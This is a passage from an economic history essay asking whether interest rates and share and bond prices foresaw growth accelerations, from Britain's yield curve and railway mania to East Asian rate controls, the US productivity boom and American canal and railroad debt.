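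The crisis example also raises doubts about causation. If forecasters become gloomier at the same time as a central bank cuts rates, b will be positive even if investors ignore growth over the next ten years. Chow and colleagues planned to address this by studying announcements of new patents, which might raise expected growth for reasons unrelated to monetary policy, but that part was unfinished in the November 2023 version, which is the source of the coefficients above. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version again finds that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

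### Rates and the growth that followed

Even if expected growth raises interest rates, rates are a good forecast only if those expectations are right. Chow and colleagues plot yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against GDP growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

The British yields are the longest series, but by 2022 only 28 of their year-end observations had a full decade of growth after them, and these cover just three non-overlapping decades. Over those decades, populations aged, capital markets became more integrated and real rates declined across the advanced economies. Growth slowed too, and two declining series will be correlated even if they are unrelated. Chow and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call the evidence suggestive.

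The American data alone do not fit the pattern at the ten-year horizon. Ten-year inflation-linked bonds yielded more than 4% at the start of 2000, and the economy grew slightly less than 2% a year over the next decade, which included the financial crisis. The bonds yielded less than zero at the end of 2012, and the economy grew slightly more than 2% a year over the next decade.

A longer record exists for Britain, although it concerns recessions and recoveries. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Interaction Between the Yield Curve and the Business Cycle*, Pickering (2025) asks whether the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted growth between 1800 and 1913. He uses consols for the long-term rate and three-month commercial bills for the short-term rate. In the United States since the mid-twentieth century, short-term rates have tended to rise above long-term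 rates, called an *inversion* of the yield curve, before recessions and not at other times.

The yield curve inverted 60 times in nineteenth-century Britain, and in two thirds of those cases no recession followed within 18 months. About half of the 23 recessions came without an inversion in the 18 months before. The size of the gap between long-term and short-term rates was more informative. When long-term rates were high relative to short-term rates, GDP, share prices and wholesale prices tended to rise over the next year and a half. This relationship was strongest before 1821, while the Bank of England was not exchanging its notes for gold.

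One explanation is that investors foresaw recessions. If they expected short-term rates to fall in a recession, they would accept a lower yield on long-term bonds beforehand. Pickering tests this by calculating what consols would have yielded if investors had known the future path of short-term rates. Between 1821 and 1870, actual yields tended to move in the opposite direction to these perfect-foresight yields, and after 1870 the two had no significant relationship. Consol yields also varied more than perfect foresight would allow, much as Shiller found for share prices.

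Pickering thinks the Bank of England better explains why the yield curve predicted growth. Near the peak of a boom, gold tended to flow out of the Bank, which raised short-term rates to protect its reserves. After 1844, these rates rose by about 1.5 percentage points on average in the two years before a recession. The yield curve could therefore predict growth without any foresight from bondholders, because it reflected the Bank's reaction to events that had already begun. This also limits what British bonds can show about the Industrial Revolution. Bond yields did not predict short-term rates a few years ahead, so investors had probably not priced in productivity growth several decades ahead.

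### Fast growth under controlled rates in East Asia

The accelerations in East Asia after the Second World War were much larger than Britain's. Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, and South Korea, Taiwan and later China had similar periods of growth. With impatience at 1% and σ = 1, consumption growth of 8% per person implies a real interest rate of 9%. Even with the average coefficient that Chow and colleagues estimate, the rate would be above 5%, so the effect should have been easy to see.

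But governments controlled interest rates in all four economies. Japan capped deposit rates and many loan rates in 1947, and banks had to buy government bonds at below-market yields. China's central bank set deposit and lending rates for decades and removed its last formal ceiling on deposit rates only in 2015. In 1965, the South Korean government roughly doubled the rates that banks paid on time deposits, to as much as 30%. That increase came from a change in policy, so it is weak evidence of what savers expected.

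Restrictions on moving money abroad made the controls more effective. Japanese savers who thought domestic rates were too low could not simply buy American bonds, so most accepted the low rates. Borrowers whom the banks turned away paid much higher rates in informal markets, especially in South Korea and Taiwan. Those rates are not a good substitute, because they included a large premium for the risk of default.

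Even without the controls, the signal would have been imperfect. In a small economy open to foreign capital, people who expect to become richer can borrow from abroad, so the interest rate depends mostly on growth in the rest of the world. If South Korea had been fully open in 1965, its residents might have foreseen the next thirty years perfectly and barely changed the interest rate they paid. The same mechanism should weaken the cross-country relationship in Chow and colleagues' regressions, at least among economies with open capital markets.

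Low real rates also accompanied fast growth outside East Asia. *Are high real interest rates bad for world economic growth?* reports that realised real rates in the major economies were below the growth rate of income for much of 1950 to 1979. In the 1980s, the world economy grew rapidly while real rates were unprecedentedly high. The earlier figures understate what lenders expected to earn, because inflation in the 1970s was higher than many of them had expected.

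### The American productivity boom

The United States from the mid-1990s is a much better test, because investors traded freely and could buy inflation-linked bonds for most of the period. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, dates the productivity boom from about 1996 and says it lasted around eight years. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year, up from 1.7% before. Growth then returned to its old rate, but output per hour remained about 14% above its previous trend.

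Klein finds that real interest rates rose during the boom. The government's first ten-year inflation-linked bond, issued in January 1997, paid 3.375% a year above inflation, and the one issued in January 2000 paid 4.25%. This rise of about 0.9 points is in the direction expected from faster growth, and its size is plausible for a growth acceleration of 1.9 points.

Yields matched the timing of the boom less well. In January 1997, an investor with perfect foresight would have expected seven more years of fast growth, raising average growth over a ten-year bond's life by about 1.3 percentage points. By January 2000, only four years of fast growth remained, which would raise the average by about 0.8 points. The boom should therefore have raised ten-year yields most near its start and less as its end approached. Instead, yields rose, as if investors recognised the boom only gradually and then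 expected it to last. By January 2004, when the boom was ending, a new ten-year bond paid 2%.

Monetary policy complicates this reading. The US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate in 1999 and cut it sharply after the economy weakened in 2001. Yields fell far more after 2000 than the end of the boom alone can explain. Klein also thinks policy was probably too loose during the boom, in which case real rates understated the effect of faster growth. The United States first issued inflation-linked bonds after the boom had started, so there is no direct measure of American real yields from before it.

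### Which episodes can test the market

An episode is a fair test only if investors were free to set interest rates and growth changed enough for its effect on rates to stand out from other influences. Growth changed too little during the Industrial Revolution, and although the East Asian accelerations were large enough, governments set the rates. Chow and colleagues' surveys provide good evidence that expectations and rates are related, but they cannot show whether anyone foresees an acceleration that forecasters miss. Chow and colleagues also drop cases in which forecasters revised expected growth by more than half a point between surveys. Their results therefore come mostly from small changes of opinion, and applying them to AI requires a very long extrapolation.

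A bond whose payments depended on economic growth would avoid much of this difficulty, because investors would price growth directly. France once issued such bonds. *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate* (Panageas, 2026) uses them to measure growth adjusted for risk, and finds that this was higher than the safe interest rate. Most governments have never issued anything similar, so researchers usually have to infer expected growth from ordinary or inflation-linked bonds.

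The American boom is therefore the only growth acceleration in this section with both market interest rates and a direct measure of real yields. Investors got the direction right, but yields peaked about halfway through the boom.

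## Canal and railway shares in Britain, 1790 to 1850

Canal and railway shares test investors' foresight more directly than interest rates do, because they were claims on the profits of a particular new technology, while interest rates can only reflect expectations for the whole economy. They were also a large part of the stock market. Global Financial Data's *Finance and Transports in Britain in the 1800s* puts transport companies at about 30% of the British market's value from 1807 to the 1830s, and at over half during the railway boom of the 1840s.

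### Canals that paid and canals that did not

A canal had to cross other people's land, so its promoters needed an Act of Parliament, which also gave the company the right to issue shares and charge tolls. Parliament authorised the Birmingham Canal in 1768, and the company raised £70,000 by selling 500 shares at £140 each. Manufacturers bought 23% of them, according to the history site Forging Modernity. The canal cost £112,400, and the company covered the difference with short-term loans and its early profits. When the first stretch reached the coal mines at Wednesbury, the price of household coal in Birmingham halved overnight. Canals could cut prices so much because a horse that could pull one ton on a road could pull thirty tons or more on a boat, according to Narron and Skeie, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

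By 1792 a £140 share in the Birmingham Canal sold for £900, a gain of about 8% a year over 24 years, before dividends. Such gains attracted imitators, and Canal & River Trust's *The canal age* counts 44 Acts between 1791 and 1795 for new canals, few of which made money for investors. The early canals had linked mines and factories that already had heavy goods to move. Many of the later ones ran through farming country with much less traffic. Canal Junction's *History of canals in the UK, Canal Mania, decline and regeneration* notes that some never earned their shareholders anything, and that builders abandoned the Dorset and Somerset Canal before finishing it.

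In 1825, the Quarterly Review published figures for 80 canal companies. The ten most successful paid dividends averaging 27.6% of their original capital, while 23 companies, with over a quarter of all the capital, paid nothing. The overall average dividend was about 6%.

Buyers in the 1790s had little information except the dividends of the early canals, which were misleading. Arnold and McCartney (2011), in *‘Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition’*, estimate returns for a set of major canals and find that the companies' accounts understated how much money shareholders had put in. If shareholders had invested £200 for each share recorded at £100, a £20 dividend would look like a 20% return when it was 10%. Arnold and McCartney (2008) found that the accounts of seven major canals did not show profit separately.

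### The railway threat to canal shares

If canal investors had foreseen the railways, canal share prices should have fallen before the railways opened. A share that pays £10 a year is worth £200 if investors discount at 5%. If they learn that a railway will open in ten years and cut the dividend to £4, the price should drop at once to about £126.

The evidence on whether this happened is patchy. The trustees of the Bridgewater Canal clearly saw the danger. They opposed the bill for a Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1825, and Bridgewater Canal's *Competition & Conflict* reports that they gave way only when the canal's beneficiary received 1,000 railway shares and the right to appoint three directors. Canal companies in Nottinghamshire were more complacent. In 1832 a new railway let Leicestershire's mines undercut Nottinghamshire's, and the canal companies refused to cut their tolls enough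 for the Nottinghamshire mines to compete. The owners of those mines responded by promoting their own railway.

Transport's steady share of stock market value up to the 1830s suggests that canal shares did not collapse early, although the figure is too coarse to rule out a gradual decline. Canal shareholders could also hope that a railway would buy them out, because a canal company could obstruct a railway's bill in Parliament. Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal* quotes an estimate that about a third of the canal mileage eventually came under railway control, often at the canal companies' own request. A high canal share price in 1830 could mean that investors had ignored railways, or that they expected a railway to buy them out.

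### The boom of the 1830s

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830 and was soon paying dividends of 9% to 10%. Promoters then launched dozens of other lines, most of them in 1836 and 1837. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, estimates that the capital invested in this boom equaled roughly 13% of a year's GDP, comparable to about $2 trillion in the United States of 2010. Share prices fell in 1837, and the lines cost about twice as much as planned, but investors who kept their shares eventually earned more than the market as a whole.

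The historian M. C. Reed compared the forecasts that six of these railways made in 1836 with their results in 1843. The figures appear in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), a study of the boom that followed.

| Six railways combined | Forecast in 1836 | Result in 1843 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.7 million | £11.6 million |
| Yearly revenue | £1.05 million | £0.84 million |
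| Yearly profit | £0.59 million | £0.52 million |
| Profit as a share of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Revenue kept growing, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 it was within 5% to 10% of the forecasts, which is remarkably close for a new technology. So investors in the 1840s had recently seen a railway boom collapse, heard the sceptics call it a folly, and then watched the railways succeed.

### How a partly paid share worked

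New railway companies sold partly paid shares. Suppose a share has a face value of £50 and the buyer pays a deposit of £5. The company will demand the other £45 in calls as it builds the line. If investors think the fully paid share will be worth £50, the partly paid share is worth £5 (ignoring discounting), because its owner still has to pay £45. A small change in the expected value of the fully paid share therefore causes a large percentage change in the price of the partly paid one.

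| Expected value of the finished share | Calls still to pay | Value of the partly paid share | Gain or loss on the £5 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £55 | £45 | £10 | +100% |
| £50 | £45 | £5 | 0 |
| £47 | £45 | £2 | −60% |
| £40 | £45 | −£5 | −200% |

In the last row, the owner would have to pay someone £5 to take the share away.

Suppose an investor pays £100 for 20 of these shares, which commits her to paying another £900 in five calls of £9 a share. After the first two calls, she has spent £460. Meanwhile construction costs have risen, and investors now think a fully paid share will be worth only £35. With £27 still to pay, each of her shares is worth £8. The third call requires £180, but all 20 shares would fetch only £160. If she has no other money, she can sell eleven shares for £88 and use £81 of it to pay the call on the other nine. Other shareholders face the same call in the same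 week, so many of them will be selling too.

Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that partly paid shares amplified the promotion boom. Small deposits magnified investors' returns and let many schemes start at the same time, and later calls for the unpaid capital pushed share prices down. In November 1845, The Times listed 1,263 new schemes that would need £563 million, slightly more than Britain's GDP for the year. With deposits of 10%, investors could have subscribed to all of them for £56 million up front.

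### From 1843 to 1850

Odlyzko's figures for the whole industry show how quickly Parliament authorised new lines and how long the building took.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles open | Investment (% of GDP) | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 1.0 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 1.0 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 2.4 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 5.2 | £2,470 |
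| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 7.3 | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 5.7 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 2.5 | £1,918 |

Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848, and companies had opened roughly 5,300 new miles by 1852. Almost all the money came from private individuals. In 1847 they spent more than twice as much on railways as the government spent on its armed forces.

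Share prices peaked well before construction did. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, collected weekly prices for the railways operating in 1843 and for the 22 largest companies in other industries. His railway index rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845, while the index for other companies reached 1,158. Railway shares then fell 18% by the end of November. They held steady through 1846 and declined from January 1847, and the index finished 1850 at 734, 57% below its peak. Including dividends, someone who held railway shares for the full eight years gained 7%, compared with 57% on other shares.

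Railway dividends followed a similar path about two years later. They averaged 4.4% of face value at the start of 1843, rose to 7.3% in July 1847 and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850.

### Odlyzko's case that investors ignored the evidence

Promoters had to persuade Parliament that a line would attract enough traffic, so they hired *traffic takers*, who counted the coaches, passengers and goods already using the roads and canals along the route. The traffic takers assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches had. This method had worked well in the 1830s.

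Most people in the 1840s believed that traffic forecasts for earlier railways had been far too cautious. They often said that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations", and this was true of passenger numbers. One pamphlet showed that 13 railways carried 2.3 times as many passengers as forecast. But these passengers made shorter journeys than the forecasters had assumed, and many paid lower fares, so revenue only roughly matched the forecasts. Investors who overlooked this treated the forecasts for new lines as a minimum.

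Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have shown that even the forecasts were impossible:

- In 1834, coach licences in England and Wales implied about 358 million passenger-miles of travel a year, if coaches ran 60% full.
- Twice that distance, at the usual fare of two old pence a mile, would bring in £6 million.
- Adding Scotland and leaving out the roads where nobody planned a railway roughly cancel out.
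- Goods earned the railways 56% as much as passengers did in 1845, which adds about £3 million.

The total for all of Britain is £9 million a year. The traffic takers' separate forecasts for the lines approved by 1846, together with the existing railways, came to at least £24 million. Odlyzko thinks the traffic takers had counted the same travellers several times, once for each competing line. He infers that investors hoped for even more, expecting a 10% return on at least £200 million of capital by about 1850. Even if running the trains used up only a third of revenue, that return would have required £30 million a year, compared with railway revenue of £6 million in 1845.

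Actual revenue was £12.7 million in 1850 and £14.4 million in 1851. Investors had therefore overestimated revenue by a factor of two or more, but the coach method had underestimated it. Railways earned 60% more than the method's supposed limit, with little more than half the track it assumed, because the method left out economic growth. Goods traffic alone earned £6.9 million in 1851. Revenue did not reach the £24 million forecast by the traffic takers until 1859, about eight years late.

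The weakest part of Odlyzko's case is his estimate that investors expected a 10% return. Nobody surveyed them, so he infers this from speeches, advertisements and newspapers. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. Railways had absorbed £246 million of investment by 1850, so even a 5% return would have required £12.3 million of profit. Because running costs used up about half of revenue, the railways would have needed nearly £25 million of revenue, twice what they had.

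Promoters underestimated costs as well as overestimating demand. Odlyzko reports that the new lines cost about 50% more to build than projected, that running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and that revenue was 30% to 40% below projections. Together these errors would reduce a promised return of 7% to about 2.5%. A 35% revenue shortfall alone would reduce it to 4.6%, and the construction overrun alone would reduce it to 4.7%. Investors had even less excuse for missing the overruns, because it was well known that the railways of the 1830s had cost twice their estimates.

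### Campbell and Turner's defence

Gareth Campbell and John Turner, economic historians at Queen's University Belfast, argue that railway investors were rational. In a 2012 paper, Campbell argues that investors priced shares sensibly given their expectations, and that these expectations were accurate only a year or two ahead.

At the peak in August 1845, the average established railway paid a dividend of 3.15% of its share price, compared with 4.26% for other companies. A permanent 35% rise in railway dividends would have closed the gap. Dividends rose strongly until 1847, so a forecast of higher dividends appeared correct for two years.

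Campbell tests this more formally by asking, for each of 417 weeks, whether railway shares were more expensive than other shares after allowing for size, risk and the dividend growth that followed.

| Future dividend growth taken into account | Weeks in which railways were overpriced |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Two years | 0 |
| Six years | 41 |

These results are evidence against the idea that investors had stopped caring about dividends, but only weak evidence that the prices were justified. If a share pays a constant dividend forever and investors discount at 4%, the first two years of dividends make up less than 8% of its value. Investors who foresaw the increase in dividends up to 1847 still had to judge whether it would last, and most of the share's value depended on that.

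This test excluded most new railways because they paid no dividends. Campbell values them by adding unpaid calls to the share price, and finds that they were cheaper relative to face value than established lines. He takes this as further evidence of consistent pricing, but the new lines should have been much cheaper. A committee that investigated the York and North Midland Railway in 1849 found that its lines authorised before the boom earned 7.0%, while those authorised in 1845 earned 0.6% and those in 1846 less than 0.1%.

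The two sides also disagree about who the investors were. Odlyzko says that most were new to the share market. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, use extensive investor records and find that very few were naive. Railway insiders invested substantial sums themselves and did no better than other experienced investors, which makes it unlikely that they were knowingly selling bad shares to the public. In *Who Invests during Bubbles?* (2012), a summary of the research, Turner says the evidence shows that investors were not irrational either. Experienced people can still share a bad forecast, however, and Odlyzko's examples of people who misjudged the railways include Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill.

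### When investors could have known

Campbell argues that the causes of the fall were hard to predict in the summer of 1845. Most railways had paid dividends for only about five years. Newspapers first reported the potato blight in September, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 2.5% to 3.5% that autumn. Nobody knew how many of the proposed lines Parliament would approve.

Railway dividends fell because the companies had nearly tripled their track and capital. The bad harvests and the financial crisis of 1847 cannot be the main explanation, because railway revenue rose every year and doubled between 1845 and 1850. By August 1845 Parliament had approved about 3,500 miles of this expansion, and Odlyzko considers his argument conclusive only from the middle of 1846. Buying at the peak price was therefore a more defensible mistake than it looks in hindsight.

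The prices of 1846 are harder to defend. Parliament approved another 4,538 miles of railway that year, yet Campbell's index of railway shares held steady at around 1,400, about 40% above its 1843 level. In October the science writer Dionysius Lardner pointed out in the Edinburgh Review, a highly respected journal, that existing lines needed revenue of £3,000 a mile to earn 5%. Matching that revenue on the 9,000 miles then planned would require the public to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Railway shares lost nearly half their value over the next four years.

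Investors kept paying for construction after Lardner's warning, but they might have done so even if they believed him. A half-built railway earned nothing, so even someone who regretted starting one could be better off finishing it. The share price is better evidence of what investors believed, because anyone who accepted Lardner's figures could have sold.

Few people seem to have drawn the right conclusion. Lardner gave the point about 200 words in a 25,000-word article, and most critics of the boom questioned whether the country could afford to build the railways, not whether passengers would fill them. Odlyzko (2016) says only a few contemporaries recognised that common ideas about economic growth were mistaken. The information needed to value railways correctly was public in 1846, but prices could reflect it only if enough investors did the calculation.

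### Scoring the railway market

Investors were right that railways would grow. Railway revenue rose from 1.1% of GDP in 1845 to 6.0% in 1905. By the early 1920s the network had about 24,000 miles of track, four times as much as at the end of 1849 and more than the 20,000 miles that enthusiasts had imagined in 1845.

They were wrong about the size of both revenue per mile and returns. Revenue per mile never came close to Lardner's £3,000 during the boom. It fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not regain its 1845 level until 1856.

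Timing explains much of the error. James Morrison, a member of Parliament who wanted to limit railway profits, suggested in 1846 that railways might earn £28 million a year on £560 million of capital "in some 20 or 30 years". Their capital reached £560 million in 1872 and their profits reached £28 million in 1875. Investors had hoped for profits on that scale by about 1850. Discounted at 4%, a profit that arrives 25 years late is worth 62% less. Railways also needed more than twice their 1850 capital to earn the £28 million. The experience did not put investors off for long. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) finds that another boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the boom of the 1840s.

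Share prices were a fair guide to which railways would do well for about two years. Established railways whose shares were expensive relative to their dividends tended to raise those dividends over the next two years, as Campbell's theory predicts. In the fourth and fifth years the pattern reversed, and dividends grew more slowly at the railways whose shares had been most expensive by this measure. The York and North Midland had been one of the most successful railways, paying a 10% dividend for some years. Charlotte Brontë, who owned some of its shares, wrote in 1849 that they had once risen from £50 to £120 but had since fallen to £20.

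## Canal bonds and railroad securities in the United States

Private shareholders paid for most of Britain's railways, but Americans built their canals and railroads largely with borrowed money, much of it British, and state governments did most of the early borrowing. Unlike a shareholder, a bondholder never receives more than the promised payments, however profitable the project is. A bond's yield therefore depends much more on the chance that the borrower will stop paying than on how successful the canal might be.

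### The Erie Canal and its imitators

New York State began digging the Erie Canal in 1817 to connect the Hudson River with the Great Lakes. Critics mocked it as "Clinton's ditch", after the governor who promoted it. The canal cost $7 million, which tolls repaid within a decade, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thank the Erie Canal for Spreading People, Ideas and Germs Across America*. *Sovereign Debt and Repudiation* (Wallis, Sylla and Grinath, 2004) explains that the state had also set aside a salt tax and auction duties to help pay the interest. In 1824 these raised $290,000 towards an interest bill of $350,000.

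Other states followed New York in building canals but did not always levy similar taxes to support the debt. Pennsylvania began a network of canals and railroads in 1826 and borrowed to pay the interest on its earlier loans, expecting tolls to cover the interest once the network was complete. In 1835 the tolls came to $684,000 and the interest to $1.17 million.

By 1841 the states owed $198 million, a third of it for investments in banks. They had borrowed more than half of the total since 1837. Foreigners, mainly in Britain, held about half of the debt. Between 1841 and 1843, eight states and the territory of Florida defaulted. Five of the nine (Indiana, Illinois, Michigan, Maryland and Pennsylvania) had borrowed mainly for transport.

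Wallis and colleagues conclude that Indiana defaulted because land values fell, not simply because tolls were disappointing. In 1836, officials expected tolls to cover only $120,000 of the $420,000 in interest due in 1842, and planned to raise much of the rest from a property tax. But the assessed value of land fell from $8.23 an acre in 1837 to $3.73 in 1842. Wallis and colleagues calculate that if land had stayed at about $7 an acre, the state could have paid its interest with $132,000 to spare.

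However, land values partly reflected expectations about canals. In 1839, a bank that had bought Indiana's bonds on credit missed its payments, and construction stopped. Kim and Wallis (2003), in *The Market for American State Government Bonds*, report that land values in the region began falling at that point. Lenders who relied on property taxes for repayment were therefore still betting indirectly on transport.

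### What lenders charged each state

Most states refused to sell new bonds below face value, so the trading prices of existing bonds are a better guide to investors' views than issue prices. Kim and Wallis convert these trading prices into yields. Investors were already wary of Pennsylvania in the early 1830s. The state's bonds yielded 0.33 percentage points more than those of New York and Ohio in 1831, and 0.85 points more in 1835, seven years before Pennsylvania defaulted.

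The table shows average yields in London, in percent.

| State | Spring 1839 | Late 1840 | Early 1842 | First missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 4.68 | 4.91 | no quotation | none |
| New York | 4.95 | 5.70 | 6.62 | none |
| Ohio | 5.30 | 6.12 | 8.86 | none |
| Pennsylvania | 5.02 | 6.03 | 14.87 | August 1842 |
| Illinois | 5.89 | 8.05 | 26.78 | January 1842 |
| Indiana | 5.92 | 8.22 | 26.00 | January 1841 |

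In the spring of 1839, lenders correctly judged Indiana and Illinois the riskiest of the six states but charged little for the risk. Indiana, which defaulted less than two years later, paid 1.24 percentage points more than Massachusetts. If a default would cost lenders half their money, that premium would fairly compensate them for a 2.5% chance of default each year.

Pennsylvania is the market's clearest mistake, since its bonds yielded less than Ohio's as late as the end of 1840. This was probably due to one large buyer, the Bank of the United States of Pennsylvania, which the state had chartered in 1836 in return for a promise of up to $6 million in loans. Between November 1837 and April 1839, the yield on Pennsylvania's bonds in Philadelphia stayed between 4.42% and 4.65%. Kim and Wallis attribute this steadiness to the bank's purchases. The bank closed in February 1841, and by early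 March the yield had jumped from about 6% to 9.5%. The low yields partly reflected lower risk, because the state really was less likely to default while it had a bank to borrow from, but they were a poor guide to the prospects of Pennsylvania's canals.

Investors then became too pessimistic about the financially sound states. In May 1842 Ohio, which never missed a payment, sold $400,000 of bonds at 60% of face value, giving the buyers a yield of about 10%.

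Bi and Traum (2016), in *Sovereign Risk and Fiscal (In)attention*, suggest that investors had not been paying attention to state finances. They counted articles on the subject in American and British newspapers and found no increase while the debts were growing, then a lasting jump when the crisis began. Before 1840, the prices of the state bonds they studied stayed between $90 and $120 per $100 of face value. Investors could still have distinguished somewhat between states within that range, because one extra percentage point of yield lowers the price of a twenty-year bond by only about $11. In *Sovereign Risk and Fiscal Information* (2019), they find that during the crisis, news about a state's finances raised the price of its bonds if its policies were sound and lowered it if they were not.

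These yields do not show whether lenders could tell a good canal from a bad one. Most of the canals Ohio started in the late 1830s never made a profit, but the state raised property taxes to pay the interest. Maryland's investments in railroads, notably the Baltimore and Ohio, earned roughly enough to cover the debt that financed them, while the Chesapeake and Ohio Canal earned the state nothing. Maryland owed the money for both, so the yields on its bonds could not reflect a preference among lenders for the railroad over the canal.

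### Land grants and the Northern Pacific

After the defaults, many states restricted their own borrowing, and private companies built most of the later railroads. Congress helped by granting them about 130 million acres between 1850 and 1871, usually in alternate squares on either side of the track. A railroad raises the value of the land around it, and a grant let the builder keep some of that increase. The company could sell the land to settlers, who would then send their crops by rail. But it needed money before the settlers came, so it sold bonds.

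Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker who had sold the Union's bonds during the Civil War, agreed in 1870 to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific. The line was to run from Lake Superior to the Pacific, mostly through country with very few settlers. Cooke offered the bonds at face value and 7.3% interest. Because he held the price fixed, investors' doubts left bonds unsold instead of raising the yield. His bank advanced the railroad its own money to keep construction going, and the bank closed on 18 September 1873.

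Other banks failed, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. There was no appreciable new railroad investment until 1879, according to Financial History (2023). *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2012) reports that more than half of all American corporate bonds defaulted between 1871 and 1879, many of them issued by railroads that had expanded too fast. By 1876, about half of the railroad companies, with half of the country's mileage, had gone into receivership, according to a history quoted in *The Panic of 1873* (Last Best Hope of Earth, 2020). In receivership, a court-appointed manager ran the railroad while its creditors negotiated, so the trains usually kept moving.

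Over a quarter of corporate bonds defaulted in the next major wave of defaults, from 1891 to 1896. The Northern Pacific, the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe all entered receivership in 1893, and by the middle of 1894 receivers controlled roughly a quarter of the country's railroad mileage. Some companies failed repeatedly, including the Chicago, Peoria and St. Louis Railway, which defaulted five times between 1893 and 1919.

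Debt made errors of timing especially costly. At 7.3% interest, an unpaid debt doubles in about ten years. A railroad built on borrowed money that waited a decade for traffic would owe twice its original cost, and its lenders would usually foreclose long before then. Falling prices made this worse, because freight rates declined while interest payments stayed fixed.

### What the railroads were worth to the country

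The economy suffered much less than the bondholders. Giesecke and colleagues find that waves of corporate default between 1866 and 2010 had no significant effect on output, whereas banking crises had lasting effects. The 1870s are hard to classify because they had both a default wave and a banking crisis. The New York Fed's *Crisis Chronicles* (2016) describes the aftermath of 1873 as the longest depression on record in the United States. Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026) argues that only unemployment, which peaked at 8.25% in 1878, reached recession-like levels.

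In 1964 the economist Robert Fogel estimated the railroads' contribution to the American economy by calculating their *social saving*, the extra cost of moving the same goods by wagon and boat, the best alternative. For farm products in 1890 he put it at about 2.7% of national output. He considered this an upper bound, since without railroads people would have changed what they shipped and where they farmed. He concluded that railroads had not been indispensable to American growth.

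Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, use land prices to estimate the economic effect of railroads. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used the results to measure each county's access to markets. Farmland values rose about 1.1% for each 1% improvement in access. They estimate that removing every railroad in 1890 would have cut the total value of farmland by 64%, revised to 60% in the version published in 2016. More canals would have made up only 13% of the loss, and better country roads 20%.

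The 60% figure is a share of the value of farmland, while Fogel's 2.7% is a share of a year's national output. Donaldson and Hornbeck's published estimate amounts to about 3.2% of output a year, which is close to Fogel's.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, argue that the gains were much larger. Fogel's method assumes that workers and materials were already producing about as much as they cost. Suppose instead that a factory could turn another $100 of labour and materials into $130 of goods, but an obstacle such as scarce credit keeps it small. If a railroad brings it new customers and it expands, the country gains the extra $30 as well as the cheaper freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that railroads increased activity in counties with factories like this.

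The railroads' owners did not necessarily receive any of these gains. Higher land values benefited whoever owned the land, which included the railroads only where they still held land from grants.

### Did the transcontinental lines come too early?

The historian Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the western transcontinental railroads should not have been built when and where they were. According to Blevins's summary of the book, White sees them as political, business and social failures, and largely as vehicles for financial manipulation. According to a review from the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, White's economic argument is that promoters deceived investors about traffic and built several parallel lines across the continent. Kansas, Colorado and North Dakota ended up with very dense networks for their small populations.

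The usual reply is that the population was small because the railroads had not arrived. The Donner Summit Historical Society, which is based on the first transcontinental route, calls White's complaint a "chicken and the egg" argument, because California's farmers and manufacturers needed the railroad to reach eastern customers. If settlers come only after a railroad is built, there might never be enough traffic beforehand to justify building it.

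This is a good defence of the first line into a region but a much weaker one of the second and third, because settlers already had a way to get their wheat to market. Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimate cannot settle the matter either. It measures the effect of removing every railroad in the country at once, including the busy lines of Ohio and Illinois, so it doesn't show what a parallel line across Dakota added or what a ten-year delay would have cost.

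In a review quoted by The Week, the historian Donald Worster objected that White's complaint was merely that the railroads were in "the wrong places and in the wrong decade". That might be a forgivable mistake for the country, since the tracks were still there when the settlers came, but building too early could ruin an investor holding a 7.3% bond.

### Warnings before the defaults and returns afterwards

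Investors saw some of the danger before the crash of 1873. Mixon (2008), in *The Crisis of 1873*, studies options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. An option that pays out only if a share collapses becomes more expensive when investors think a collapse is more likely. Mixon finds that investors grew more concerned about large falls before the crash, mainly at riskier companies with more debt. The prices of shares, options and bonds reflected these risks consistently, which he takes as evidence against an irrational mania.

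So investors could tell which railroads were weak, at least shortly before the panic, but by then the railroads had already spent most of investors' money on construction. Over a longer period, from 1866 to 2008, falling share prices and volatile markets predicted waves of corporate default, but the extra yield on corporate bonds did not.

That extra yield was nevertheless about twice what bondholders lost through default, so they earned roughly 0.8 percentage points a year more than holders of government bonds. Because this average covers all kinds of companies and most of the twentieth century, it can't show that railroad lenders in particular earned more. But investors can evidently earn a decent return despite a high default rate if they own many bonds and charge enough for the risk.

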